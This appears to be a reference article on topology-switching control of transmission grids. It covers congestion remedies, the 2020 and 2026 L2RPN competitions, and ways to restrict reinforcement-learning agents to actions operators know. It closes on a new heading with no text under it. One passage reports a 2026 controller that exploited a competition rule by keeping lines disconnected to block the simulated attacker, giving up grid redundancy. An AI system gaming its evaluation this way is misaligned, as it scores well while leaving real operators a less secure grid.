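# Operator acceptance of unfamiliar topology-switching actions proposed by reinforcement-learning agents

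## Topology actions and why operators use only a few of them

A high-voltage transmission grid carries electricity from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the regions that use it. The company that runs the grid, called a transmission system operator (TSO), staffs a control room around the clock, where operators, also called dispatchers, keep the flow on every line within safe limits. One way to do that is to change how the lines connect to one another, which engineers call a topology action. Topology actions need no new equipment and cost very little, yet operators use only a small part of the range available. Since about 2019, researchers have trained reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error in a simulator, to explore the rest of that range, and the agents often find actions that operators seldom or never take. Whether operators will reject such proposals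 or learn from them is an open question, as is whether agents should keep to familiar actions or justify new ones. Most of the evidence from real control rooms concerns optimisation tools, which calculate good topologies for the day at hand rather than learning by trial and error.

### Congestion and its remedies

Every line has a thermal limit. Current heats the conductor and makes it expand, so a line that carries too much for too long sags towards the ground, where the current can jump across. Protection equipment disconnects the line before this happens. The power it carried then spreads over the remaining lines in proportions determined by physics, and one of those may overload in turn. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, 2021) describes one such cascade in a simulated grid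 of 14 substations. One overloaded line tripped, another tripped ten minutes later, and two more tripped together at the next five-minute step, one of them at more than three times its limit. This left part of the grid disconnected from the rest.

A grid is congested when some of its parts approach or exceed their limits. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) cites an estimate by regulators that congestion cost Europe about €4 billion in 2023. In Germany, where wind power is concentrated in the north and much of the demand is in the west and south, congestion management cost €2.9 billion in 2024.

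Because any line can fail without warning, TSOs apply a stricter rule than keeping every line within its limit. Under this rule, called N-1 security, the grid must stay within limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator. A line loaded to half its limit can therefore still be a problem if the failure of a neighbouring line would overload it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) ranks operators' remedies from cheapest to most expensive. The cheapest is line switching, which redirects flows by taking a line out of service or returning it to service. Next comes bus splitting, then redispatch, which means paying power plants on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and plants on the other side to produce more. Cutting off customers is the last resort.

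Bus splitting takes place at a substation, where lines, generators and loads meet. Each of these attaches to one of two or more heavy conductors, called busbars, which are joined by a switch called the coupler. While the coupler is closed, the busbars act as a single electrical node, and the flows are the same whichever busbar a line is on. Opening the coupler splits that node in two, after which power can pass between lines only if they share a busbar. In practice, operators first move elements to the busbar where they want them and then open the coupler.

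The reference topology is the grid's normal, long-proven configuration, with every line in service and usually every coupler closed.

### A triangle of three substations

Suppose three substations, A, B and C, form a triangle, joined by lines of equal reactance. (Reactance is the alternating-current counterpart of resistance, and on high-voltage lines it largely determines how power divides between paths.) A sends 150 MW to B, and C has no load or generation. The route through C has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries half as much power. That means 100 MW flows directly from A to B and 50 MW flows through C. Lines A–B and C–B can each carry 160 MW, but A–C can carry only 40 MW, so it is overloaded by 25%.

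Redispatch would clear the overload by reducing the transfer from A to B. A third of that transfer flows over line A–C, so bringing the line down to 40 MW means cutting the transfer to 120 MW. A plant near A would have to produce 30 MW less and a plant near B 30 MW more, and both would have to be paid.

Splitting C achieves the same result without that cost. Operators put line A–C on one busbar and line C–B on the other, and open the coupler. Power can no longer flow between A and B through C, so all 150 MW takes the direct line, which runs at 94% of its limit.

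| State | Flow on A–B | Flow on A–C | If A–B then fails | If A–C then fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C whole | 100 MW | 50 MW (overload) | 150 MW moves to A–C, 375% of its limit | 150 MW on A–B, within its limit |
| C whole, 30 MW redispatched | 80 MW | 40 MW | 120 MW moves to A–C, 300% of its limit | 120 MW on A–B, within its limit |
| C split | 150 MW | 0 MW | B loses all 150 MW at once | Nothing changes |

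The column for the loss of A–B explains much of operators' caution. None of the three states is N-1 secure. If A–B is lost while C is whole, the entire transfer moves to the weak line, which would soon trip too and black out B. There is a slim chance of preventing this by cutting 110 MW of demand at B quickly enough, manually or automatically, so that A–C could carry the remaining 40 MW. With C split, that chance is gone because losing A–B leaves no path from A to B. The split clears a visible overload but makes B wholly dependent on one line. Making the triangle N-1 secure by redispatch alone would require cutting the transfer to 40 MW.

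Real substations have more lines than C, and a sensible split leaves several on each side. In the triangle, splitting C achieves no more than switching out line A–C. With six lines at C, a split could keep all six in service and still steer power away from a weak one. Software for real grids tends to rule out splits that leave too few lines on one side. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes an optimiser that planners at two European TSOs are evaluating. It discards any split that would leave part of the grid isolated after a single failure, as splitting C in the triangle would. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes an optimisation tool that the Dutch TSO TenneT has for its operators. It considers only splits with at least two branches on each busbar, which also excludes splitting C.

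### How the choices multiply

Each of the k elements at a substation can connect to either of two busbars, which gives 2^k assignments. Moving every element to the opposite busbar changes nothing electrically, so only 2^(k−1) arrangements are distinct. Substation C, with two elements, has two arrangements, whole and split. A substation with six elements has 32, and one with ten has 512.

Many busbar arrangements are useless. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020) excludes those that leave a single element alone on a busbar, or generators and loads on a busbar with no line. A six-element substation then keeps 25 or 26 of its 32 arrangements. The remaining arrangements total 112 across the test grid's 14 substations, but any arrangement at one substation can be combined with any at another, which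 gives more than 23 million topologies for the whole grid. Without the filter, the grid's 56 elements would allow 2^42 topologies, or about 4.4 trillion. Switching the grid's 20 lines in or out multiplies the total by up to about a million.

The number of possible topology actions depends more on the size of the largest substations than on the number of substations. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) count 66,810 single bus-splitting actions on a 36-substation competition grid and 72,957 on a 118-substation grid. The second grid has more than three times as many substations but less than 10% more single actions, because each extra element at a substation doubles its possible arrangements, so a few large substations account for most of the total.

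Real grids have even more possible actions. One of the two European grids that Westerbeck and colleagues tested on has 67 switchable substations with 168,596 possible reconfigurations, and operators could also disconnect any of 318 lines. Even with a limit of three reconfigurations and two disconnections at a time, there are roughly 10^19 candidates. The optimiser runs on graphics processors and checks tens of thousands of candidates a second, so checking them all would take millions of years.

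### How operators choose today

Control-room operators do not work through such a list. At both TSOs in Westerbeck and colleagues' study, people look for workable topologies by hand, using experience and expert judgement, and check the promising ones in a load-flow study, which calculates what every line would carry. They do this in the planning stage, before redispatch. The German process allows about 45 minutes, and the Belgian operators aim to finish in under 30.

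Viebahn and colleagues report that operators at TenneT prefer to leave all the couplers closed if the reference topology can get through the day without overloads. When it cannot, operators fall back on "their mental model and past experience", according to Kelly and colleagues, who add that the full range of options is impossible to simulate with the tools that operators have. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes experience, predefined operating rules and manuals as the basis of most real-time decisions. Operators therefore run load-flow studies on only a handful of candidates that someone already had in mind.

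Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* that the French TSO RTE and the regional coordination centre Coreso already make some use of topology reconfiguration. But de Jong and colleagues call TSOs' use of topology control "minimal", and Han, Xu and Hill (2026) still describe topological flexibility as highly underutilised in *Power Grid Topology Control*.

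There are two explanations for why operators use only a few topology actions. The first, which De Jong and colleagues stress, is that good topologies are hard to find because they are rare and the effects of switching are nonlinear and slow to calculate. If so, software that finds good topologies fast enough should change practice more or less by itself. The second is that an unusual topology is a burden even after someone has found it. Westerbeck and colleagues write that extensive switching can save a lot of redispatch but takes the grid away from its "well-understood fully meshed state" into less secure ones. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, mention wear on the switches and a small risk of equipment failure or human error each time someone operates one. Han and colleagues are less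 concerned about wear, since a circuit breaker can often survive tens of thousands of operations. If this burden is the real obstacle, better search software will mostly give operators more topologies to check.

Both are probably true, and TenneT's own criteria reflect the second as well as the first. Groeneveld and colleagues, three of whom work at or with TenneT and its software partner,

 list four quantities that a plan for the day should keep low. One is the worst line loading after any single failure. The others are the topological depth (the number of open couplers), the number of times the topology changes, and the number of hours spent away from the reference topology. Only the line loading has to do with overloads. The rest measure how far a plan strays from normal running.

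### What a reinforcement-learning agent learns

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no information about grids and learns by acting in a simulator that advances in five-minute steps. At each step, it receives the state of the grid (flows, loads, generation, and which element is on which busbar), picks an action from its action set, the list of available actions, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to raise the expected sum of γ^t · r_t over all time steps t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Actions that led to high totals become more likely, and the others become less likely. Any preference the agent learns must therefore come from the reward. If the reward falls as the cost of running the grid rises, and stops when the grid collapses,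 then two actions with equal costs and equal prospects of survival have the same value, even if operators have used one of them every winter for twenty years and have never tried the other.

Marot and colleagues ran a 2019 competition entirely in simulation. At each step, a line with margin m (the unused fraction of its limit) added 1 − (1 − m)² to the score, and an overloaded line added nothing. Under this formula, the triangle's three lines together score about 1.5 with C whole and about 2.1 with C split, because splitting C leaves two of them idle. An agent that learned from this score would split C. The score does not depend on whether anyone has split C before, or on what would happen if A–B failed. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that the simulator's basic rules do not require N-1 security. Later competitions did add an opponent that disconnects lines.

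De Jong and colleagues observe that agents trained for topology control often learn to do nothing, since the default topology is good enough most of the time. In Subramanian and colleagues' simulations, doing nothing kept the grid running for the full week in 297 of 1,000 scenarios. Agents keep to the reference topology only as long as doing so earns reward. They were also meant from the start to find options that operators overlook. Kelly and colleagues hoped they would discover cheap flexibility that operators are "unaware of or unaccustomed to".

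### Three kinds of unfamiliar action

"Unfamiliar" can mean at least three things, and they are not equally hard to check. The division here is this reference's own.

In the mildest case of unfamiliarity, an action is new at its substation. An example is splitting substation C, if operators have always run it whole. The change fits on one substation diagram, and a load-flow study with the usual single failures will show most of its effect on the lines, though short-circuit currents and stability need separate studies.

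A combination may involve too many actions for operators to check in their heads, even when they know each action well. In a triangle of substations A, B and C, switching out line A–B leaves a path from A to B through C, and splitting C leaves the direct line, but doing both leaves B with no supply from A. This is easy to see with three substations. In a grid with dozens, each split changes the flows on which the next one acts, so experience with individual actions is a poor guide to their combined effect. Viebahn and colleagues limit TenneT's tool to three open couplers at once, but the nine substations it covers still offer 84 ways to choose which three to split, before anyone decides which line goes on which busbar.

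Finally, operators may know every topology an agent proposes but find the sequence or timing unfamiliar. A strategy is a schedule that gives the topology for each hour of a day, and ten acceptable topologies with exactly two changes in 24 hours allow more than 200,000 schedules. Subramanian and colleagues' agent, which was tested only in simulation, ended its best run for each of 601 scenarios with the same two substations split, but it split one of them first in 431 scenarios and the other first in 170. The agent chose each substation's final arrangement directly, whereas operators need a series of switching steps to split a real substation.

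Timing is also hard to judge because a change that prevents an overload at six in the evening may have to happen at noon, when every line is comfortably within its limit and the switching looks pointless. A load-flow study of the noon hour would not show why the change is needed. Operators would have to follow the forecast through the afternoon, with and without the change, and do the same for each alternative schedule. Viebahn and colleagues found that a new set of strategies every day can overwhelm operators, who need to understand each unfamiliar one thoroughly before they can use it.

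## The 2020 grid-control competition: agent sequences too hard for operators to study

The same difficulty had arisen some years earlier with reinforcement-learning agents. In 2020, the French TSO RTE and partners including TenneT and Google Research ran the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. More than 300 people took part. The winning agent got through one simulated emergency with a sequence of switching actions that the organisers thought operators would struggle to analyse. The competition took place entirely in a simulator, and the organisers report no trial with operators.

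### The grid, the opponent and the score

Entrants wrote agents for Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that calculates the flow on every line after each action. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes one-week episodes of 2,016 five-minute steps and more than 70,000 discrete actions. That count fits the larger of the competition's two grids, which had 118 substations and was used to test how agents coped with a growing share of renewables. The emergency arose on the other track, robustness, where the grid had 36 substations and 59 lines. Agents on both tracks could also redispatch power plants.

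Only the robustness track had an opponent, a small program that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The agent could not reconnect that line for a few hours. Any line that stayed overloaded for three steps (15 minutes) tripped and remained out for at least an hour. The agent could change only one substation and one line per step, and the episode ended as soon as any customer lost supply.

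For each week, an immediate blackout scored −100, matching an agent that did nothing scored 0, and keeping the grid running to the end scored 80. Another 20 points were available for reducing operating costs, but nobody earned any. The final score was the average over 24 weeks, two from each month.

Baidu's agent won the robustness track with 59.26, ahead of Huawei's with 46.89. The organisers' own expert system, which follows hand-written rules, scored about 25. The leading teams had all stalled at around 45 until Baidu changed its training method ten days before the deadline. Learning mattered less on the renewables track. Baidu scored 51.06 there, and the runner-up scored 49.32 without any learning, using a program that worked through an ordered list of 200 actions by simulating them.

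Even Baidu's winning agent was far from reliable. In nine of the 24 robustness weeks, every agent ended in a blackout. The other 15 weeks could contribute at most 50 points to the average (15 × 80 ÷ 24), so at least nine of Baidu's 59 points were partial credit for weeks that ended in a blackout. One of those weeks was dec12.1, which the organisers examined most closely.

### How Baidu's agent chose its moves

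The agent's builders, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, describe a procedure with two stages. A neural network reads the state of the grid and gives every action in its set a probability. The agent keeps the 100 most probable actions, tries each in a one-step simulation, and discards any that break the rules. From the rest it picks the action a that minimises

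max over all lines i of (I_i / I_max,i),

where I_i is the current that line i would carry after the action and I_max,i is its limit. In other words, it picks the action that leaves the worst-loaded line least loaded.

Baidu's team trained only the network. They made many copies of it, added random noise to each copy's parameters, ran the copies through simulated episodes, and moved the original's parameters towards those of the copies with the highest reward. Each round used 10,000 episodes, and the network needed about a hundred rounds to perform well. The reward was how long the grid survived, and neither stage gave an action any preference for being familiar to operators.

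The agent chooses each action from the current state of the grid, so a "sequence" is several such choices in a row rather than a plan made in advance. Training gives the network a kind of foresight by making it more likely to choose actions that help the grid survive later. But that foresight is spread across a few million parameters, so operators have no written plan to read.

Most of the time, the agent's behaviour would have looked normal in a control room. It made 299 substation reconfigurations over the 24 weeks, or about 12 a week. More than 70% of its sequences had one reconfiguration before the agent went back to doing nothing, more than 20% had two or three, and fewer than 10% had four or more. The best teams also gave their agents simple rules, such as leaving the grid alone when no line is near its limit and returning to the initial configuration when possible.

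### Scenario dec12.1

The grid became hard to manage at 6 a.m. on 11 December, when the opponent disconnected the line between substations 26 and 30. This was the third attack that Marot and colleagues highlight in their account of the week. The very-high-voltage line had supplied much of the demand in one corner of the grid, and its power moved to the smaller lines serving the same area. Some of these overloaded immediately and others had little margin left, so relieving one line could easily overload another. New overloads appeared as demand kept rising until 10 a.m.

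Over those four hours, Baidu's agent took 20 actions, an average of one every 12 minutes. The episode involved seven substations, and some of the actions formed combinations of three to five. The agent could change only one substation per step, so a combination of five changes would take longer than the 15 minutes before an overloaded line trips. Unless the agent started before the overload, the early changes had to keep the line in service until the later ones could take effect.

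No other agent survived the attack. Marot and colleagues do not trace each failure, but attribute the difficulty to how quickly and precisely the flows had to be balanced. More than 80% of the runner-up's sequences contained only one action, but a shortage of long sequences cannot fully explain the failures. The third-placed agent also failed here, although it produced sequences of up to 15 reconfigurations elsewhere in the competition. Survival probably depended on finding the right changes in time.

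Baidu's agent then lost the grid to another attack, which the organisers thought "a human could most probably have solved". They also list dec12.1 among the weeks that looked nearly impossible without voltage control or load shedding, neither of which the agents had. These two judgements are hard to reconcile, unless the organisers were imagining a human with the full set of control-room tools. Nobody tested whether an operator could get through the week.

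### Why more than three actions are hard to study

Marot and colleagues call some of the agent's sequences "super-human" because, they write, operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. The label is not based on a contest that people lost. "Depth" in their remark means the number of actions combined, whereas topological depth is the distance from the reference topology. For example, an agent that splits a substation and later rejoins it has taken two actions but ended at a topological depth of zero.

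The organisers do not explain why the limit should be three, but it is plausible because longer sequences are much harder to understand. A computer can quickly check whether a five-action sequence is safe by simulating the loss of each of the 59 lines after each action, which takes 295 load-flow calculations. To understand the sequence, an operator would also want to know whether all five actions are needed, whether the order matters, and whether something simpler would do. The number of ways to carry out some or all of the actions in some order rises from 15 with three actions to 325 with five, and the operator would have to follow each one through a morning of rising demand.

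A computer could run all 325 as well, but somebody would still have to interpret the results, and at 6 a.m. on 11 December there were 15 minutes before the first lines tripped. An engineer with a free week could probably work out what the agent had done. Whether a sequence is too hard to study therefore depends on the time available, and the longest sequences tend to come up when operators have the least time.

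### Would the agent make a good assistant?

Marot and colleagues conclude from the agent's failure on the last attack that AI is better regarded as an assistant to the operator than as an autonomous agent in charge of the grid. The failure is a good reason not to leave the agent in charge, but a much weaker reason to think it would make a good assistant, because an assistant's proposals are useful only if the operator can judge them. In dec12.1, the agent's proposals were hardest to judge where it performed best, and the organisers thought a person would have handled the attack it failed on without its help.

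The agent chooses one action at a time, so an operator that morning would have received a new request about every 12 minutes, each building on the ones before. The agent could not have presented a finished five-step plan in advance, although engineers could have produced a provisional one by running it forward on a forecast. Refusing the third of the five changes would have left the grid in a configuration that was only meant to be temporary. The agent could have continued from there, since it always works from the current state, but it might not have had a good move left.

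It is unknown whether operators would have accepted such sequences. Marot and colleagues say only that operators might prefer the winner's mid-sized sequences to those of its rivals, and they offer no evidence from operators. The grid was synthetic, so no operator had years of experience with it or habits that an action could break. The case shows that an agent can produce sequences that specialists find hard to analyse, but it cannot show that operators reject them.

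The organisers also argue, more convincingly, that applying agents to the operators' own grid could extend what operators know about its flexibility. Such study can take place in an office well before an emergency, with time to analyse a five-action sequence. It would still require a simulator that includes whatever might make the sequence unacceptable in practice.

### What the simulator left out

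Kelly and colleagues list three constraints that operators must always respect: the thermal limits of equipment, the permitted voltage range, and the balance between generation and demand. The agents had to manage only the first because the simulator handled the other two. The simulator also left out the protection equipment that disconnects faulty elements within milliseconds. A sequence that kept every line within its thermal limit might therefore have been unworkable for reasons the score did not account for.

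According to Zhou and colleagues, the simulator makes topology changes much cheaper than redispatch so that agents will explore them. That was reasonable for a research competition, but it gave the agent little incentive to take fewer than its 20 actions. The limit of one substation per step was meant to reflect how much a person can do in a given time, yet it permits 12 substation changes an hour. The simulator also adds no cost for wear or for the attention of the people who would have to order and check the changes.

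The opponent was only a partial substitute for an N-1 security check, since it tested only the lines it attacked. An agent could leave the grid exposed to a dozen other failures without penalty if none of them occurred. Baidu's selection rule does not check for these failures either, because it uses line loadings calculated after an action with no further failure.

Agents do not reliably cope with a danger that was missing from their training. Marot and colleagues compare Baidu's winner with an earlier Baidu agent, trained for a competition on the same grid but without an opponent attacking lines. The earlier agent scored 58.21 under the old rules and 19.10 with attacks. The winner, which was trained with attacks, scored 71.21 under the old rules and 61.05 with attacks. Since line attacks alone can cut an agent's score by two-thirds, we can't assume that the sequences it uses most would still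 work if voltage limits or realistic switching costs were added.

Some omissions made the task harder than real operation, because the agents could not adjust voltages or, as a last resort, disconnect customers, as operators can. A fair comparison must give the agent and the operator the same tools.

### Where such agents stand in 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since 2020, but researchers still judge them mainly on whether the grid survives. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), for example, tests a new agent on reward, steps survived and decision time, and treats decision time as the most relevant of the three for practical use. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that operators must also be able to audit an agent's recommendations, a separate problem that success on such benchmarks does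 not solve.

The highest survival figure comes from a small grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) built an agent modelled on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The agent searches a tree of possible action sequences and favours those that keep the grid running longest. On a grid with 14 substations and 203 distinct actions, it survived an average of 98.43% of a four-week episode, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. Zetto and colleagues consider this benchmark effectively solved.

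Their best agent's only reward was one point for each step the grid kept running. They also tried a reward that combined several aims, including staying close to the reference topology, and survival fell to about 56%. That reward also included operating costs, overloads and spare line capacity, so the drop can't be attributed to the preference for familiar configurations. Still, the result gives designers who care only about survival no reason to add such a preference. The agents return to the reference topology when every line is below 75% of its limit, but they begin their search only when a line reaches 98%. That would often be far too late for a TSO that has to be ready for the loss of a neighbouring line.

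A tree search could in principle help operators, since software could display the winning branch as a sequence. Zetto and colleagues leave explanations to future work, and they do not report how long their agent's sequences are or how often it switches.

L2RPN returned in 2026 under AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project whose partners include RTE and TenneT. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller entered in the competition that completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, on a grid with 118 buses and 186 lines. Its score of 64.39 is not comparable with Baidu's 59.26, because the new scoring formula also rewards the use of renewable energy. The controller, which is not a reinforcement-learning agent, generates candidate actions by search and optimisation, simulates each for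 ten minutes of grid time, and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. The team also tested learned components and found no detectable benefit. A policy trained to choose actions directly did worse after training than before.

The controller is easier to audit than Baidu's agent in one respect, because anyone with the same inputs can reproduce each decision and see which alternatives it rejected. But the 2026 rules allow much denser switching. They divide the grid into three regions and permit one substation change and one line change in each, so a controller can make up to six topology changes in a five-minute step. Krame Kadurha and colleagues do not report how many changes their controller usually combines or how often it acts, and they did not test it with operators.

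They openly describe how the controller exploits a competition rule. The opponent cannot start an attack in a region while any of the lines it may target there is already out of service. The controller therefore tries to keep one such line disconnected in each of the three regions, without first simulating whether disconnecting it is safe. Over 764 trial weeks, it faced 62 attacks and completed 706 weeks with this trick, compared with 2,378 attacks and 679 completed weeks without it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy. On a real grid, lightning could also disable another line, so operators would be right to refuse to keep those three lines disconnected.

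## Restricting agents to familiar actions

A TSO could avoid many refusals by limiting an agent to actions its operators already accept. The agent would still choose when and where to act, but it could not propose a split that nobody in the control room had seen.

The best argument for restricting agents to familiar actions is that engineers can check a short list in advance. Each new bus split needs studies of line flows, short-circuit currents and stability. Partly for this reason, *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations and Discrete Load Growth* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) recommends working with a few topologies that engineers have already studied. If the studies took an hour per action, one engineer would need more than 30 years to check the 36-substation competition grid's roughly 67,000 bus-splitting actions, but only five weeks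 to check a list of 200.

Operators can also become familiar with a list of 200 actions, so they would need to check a 6 a.m. proposal only against that morning's conditions. A third argument is that agents learn faster with a short list because they have fewer actions to try. Van der Sar and colleagues warn that too large an action set can prevent training from converging. Most of the agents they surveyed for the two largest competition grids kept between 0.3% and 2.8% of the bus-splitting actions.

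Those researchers were mainly trying to make learning manageable, though, and an action common in their simulations may be one operators have never used. They also tested their restrictions on simulated grids, where no operator had to accept or refuse the agent's actions.

### A hard limit or a penalty

Let F be the set of familiar actions. A hard limit requires every action a to lie in F, and the agent never gets to choose anything else. A penalty leaves the whole action set open but changes the reward to

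r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · d(a, F),

where r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in grid state s, d(a, F) is the distance from a to the nearest action in F, and λ sets the price of each unit of distance. For actions in F, the distance is zero. One simple measure of distance is the number of lines, generators and loads that would end up on a different busbar than under the closest familiar action.

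On an ordinary day, the two can behave similarly. If λ is €2,000 and an unfamiliar action is at distance 3, the agent will choose it only if it saves at least €6,000 more than the best familiar one, which few actions will do.

A hard limit to familiar actions and a penalty for unfamiliar ones work differently in an emergency. Under a hard limit, if no familiar action clears the overload, the agent can only take the least bad one or do nothing, even if an excluded action would save the grid. This is a serious drawback, but operators can plan for it because they know the agent may run out of options. They can turn to redispatch or, if necessary, cut off customers. If unfamiliar actions are only penalized, the prospect of a blackout outweighs almost any penalty, so the agent turns to unfamiliar actions just when operators have the least time to check them.

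A large enough λ prevents this, but only by turning the penalty into a hard limit, and no value of λ gives operators more time. If an agent earns one point for each step the grid survives, and γ is 0.99, all future survival is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Once λ · d exceeds 100, a well-trained agent will let the grid collapse rather than take the action.

A designer could also have the agent search F first and consider other actions only if nothing in F works. Some rule-based programs already search in stages. One in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) first looks for an action that would leave the grid able to withstand certain line failures. If it finds none, it takes the action that most reduces the highest line loading. If the first stage searched only familiar actions, software could label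 any action from the second stage as unfamiliar. Operators would then know which proposals needed a closer look, but they would still need time to examine them.

### Keeping the actions that simulations use most

Most teams use a hard limit and fill F by simulation. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, describe how Huawei's runner-up in the 2020 competition did this, using four programs in turn:

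1. The Teacher acts whenever a line exceeds 92.5% of its limit. It simulates all 66,918 topology actions and takes the one that leaves the worst-loaded line least loaded. After many scenarios, the developers rank the actions by how often the Teacher chose them and keep the top of the list. Huawei's team kept 208, of which 62 came from a Teacher that had to cope with forced line outages.
2. The Tutor follows fixed rules. When a line exceeds 90% of its limit, it tries actions from the list of 208, and it records what it chose and in what state of the grid.
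3. The Junior is a neural network that learns to copy the Tutor.
4. The Senior is a reinforcement-learning agent that starts from the Junior's parameters and improves them by trial and error, using the same list.

"Familiar" here means frequent in simulation. The procedure does not depend on whether operators have ever used any of the 208 actions. Van der Sar and colleagues list "expert reduction" as a separate method, but say that it is hard to find out what the expertise consisted of and that it may also have come from simulations. RTE had selected 30 of the 2,030 actions on one later agent's list.

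Simple safety rules remove too few actions to replace this ranking. Requiring at least two lines on each busbar in use still leaves 65,985 actions on the 36-substation grid, almost 99% of the total.

Lehna and colleagues tested improved versions on the 2020 competition's 24 weeks, repeating each with 30 random seeds. The original Tutor averaged 38.44 points. They built another Teacher, which simulated each action together with the loss of one line at a time and favoured actions whose worst outcome was least severe. Adding 300 of the actions it chose to the list raised the Tutor's score to 41.88. A rule for returning to the original topology raised it to 48.90. The Senior, with the longer list and the same rule, scored 49.12, statistically indistinguishable from the Tutor's result.

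Lehna and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on choosing the right action set. That is encouraging for a TSO, because engineers can read through a list of 508 actions but not a neural network's parameters. The Senior's one clear advantage was that it found its actions faster than the improved Tutor.

Even if engineers check every action on the list, they still don't know how the actions will work in combination or when the agent will use them. There are nearly 1.5 million ways to pick three actions from 208, and studying each action separately doesn't cover any of these combinations. In one July week, the improved Tutor used only actions that were on the list or restored the original topology, yet it behaved so unstably that Lehna and colleagues considered it less than ideal for a real substation. They suspect that the highest line loading was hovering around the 90% threshold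 and kept triggering new actions.

### Imitating an expert

An agent can also learn by copying others' choices instead of discovering its own. De Jong and colleagues argue that this leaves less uncertainty about what the agent will do. They trained a neural network to copy the decisions of two rule-based programs operating a simulated grid of 14 substations. One program, the greedy expert, always took the action that most reduced the highest line loading. The other, the N-1 expert, also accounted for the possible failure of any of several lines.

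With every line in service, the network got through 96.3% of days without a blackout, compared with 99.7% for the greedy expert, 100% for the N-1 expert and 59.8% for doing nothing. Versions of the network that ran a few simulations before acting nearly matched the experts or did slightly better. The fastest network took less than a thousandth of a second per decision, while the N-1 expert took almost five seconds.

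But these experts are programs, and the switching of the safer one, the N-1 expert, would not obviously suit a control room. Over the same scenarios, the N-1 expert took 51,716 actions and the greedy expert took 25,843. The N-1 expert followed 36.4% of its actions with another, compared with 7.5% for the greedy expert. An agent that copied the N-1 expert faithfully would switch often and in longer sequences, which the organisers of the 2020 competition expected operators to find hard to study.

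*Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017) describes an attempt to imitate real operators instead, using years of records from RTE. The records list the changes operators made but not the reasons for them. Operators reconfigure a substation for maintenance as well as to protect a line, so the researchers had to work out which changes were remedies. For each recorded change, they simulated the grid without it. If the simulated grid broke a security limit, they counted the change as a plausible remedial action and added it to the training data.

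These changes are familiar to the operators because they had ordered them on their own grid. The test can still count maintenance work that happened to help as a deliberate remedy. It also leaves out good actions that operators never thought of, which is the flexibility researchers had hoped agents would find. As a safeguard, *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* proposes testing every action in a simulator before the software offers it to operators.

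### Reproducing operators' reasoning

Operators might accept a new action more easily if the reasoning behind it is familiar. ExpertOp4Grid is open-source software that needs no training and is based on a 2018 paper by Marot, Donnot and colleagues, *Expert system for topological remedial action discovery in smart grids*. Given an overloaded line, it maps how the surrounding grid influences the overload and searches the map for patterns that experts have described. It uses these patterns to rank the substations and topologies worth trying, then simulates the best candidates and scores each from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means the action clears every overload, while 1 means it clears the overload in question but makes others worse.

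*ExpertOp4Grid Recommender*, a successor described on the software index PyPI, starts from a file of possible actions and filters them with rules "derived from operator expertise". It then scores each type of action differently. Disconnecting a line, for example, should divert enough power to clear the overload without overloading another line. The score peaks when the diverted power is four-fifths of the way from the least useful amount to the most the grid can take.

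In the triangle of substations, line A–C carries 10 MW too much and line A–B has room for 60 MW more. Switching out A–C diverts 50 MW to A–B, which gives the action a score close to the maximum. An operator could follow that reasoning in seconds. But the action leaves B dependent on a single line, and this part of the score does not penalize that, so an action with familiar reasoning still needs an N-1 security check.

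The expert system's rules draw on operators' expertise, so its actions are probably more familiar to them than a list of the actions the Teacher chose most often. In Lehna and colleagues' simulations, it averaged 26.45 points, well below even the original Tutor. The two systems differ in more than familiarity, so the gap does not measure how much performance is lost by following operators' reasoning.

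### Returning to the reference topology

Another kind of restriction limits how long an agent may keep the grid out of its normal topology. In Lehna and colleagues' version, the rule applies once every line is below 80% of its limit. The agent looks for substations it has changed, simulates restoring each one, and does so if the result is better than making no change. This rule added seven points to the Tutor's score.

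Van der Sar and colleagues also found a gain, on a 14-substation grid without line attacks. Their agent completed 78.6% of its four-week episodes without the rule and up to 88.8% with it, although it restored substations only about two to four times per episode. Agents had to train with the rule to benefit from it, since adding it to an agent trained without it made almost no difference. Removing the rule from agents trained with it cut completion to between 34% and 54%.

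On a real grid, operators know the reference topology best, so returning to it is familiar to them. Because the rule applies only when the grid is safe, it seldom conflicts with survival. A preference built into the reward competes with survival at every step, which may partly explain why Zetto and colleagues' agent survived for much less time with such a reward. However, every return requires more switching. TenneT's criteria count both topology changes and hours away from the reference topology, so an agent that returns quickly after every overload may reduce those hours but add topology changes.

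### Choosing a few topologies in advance

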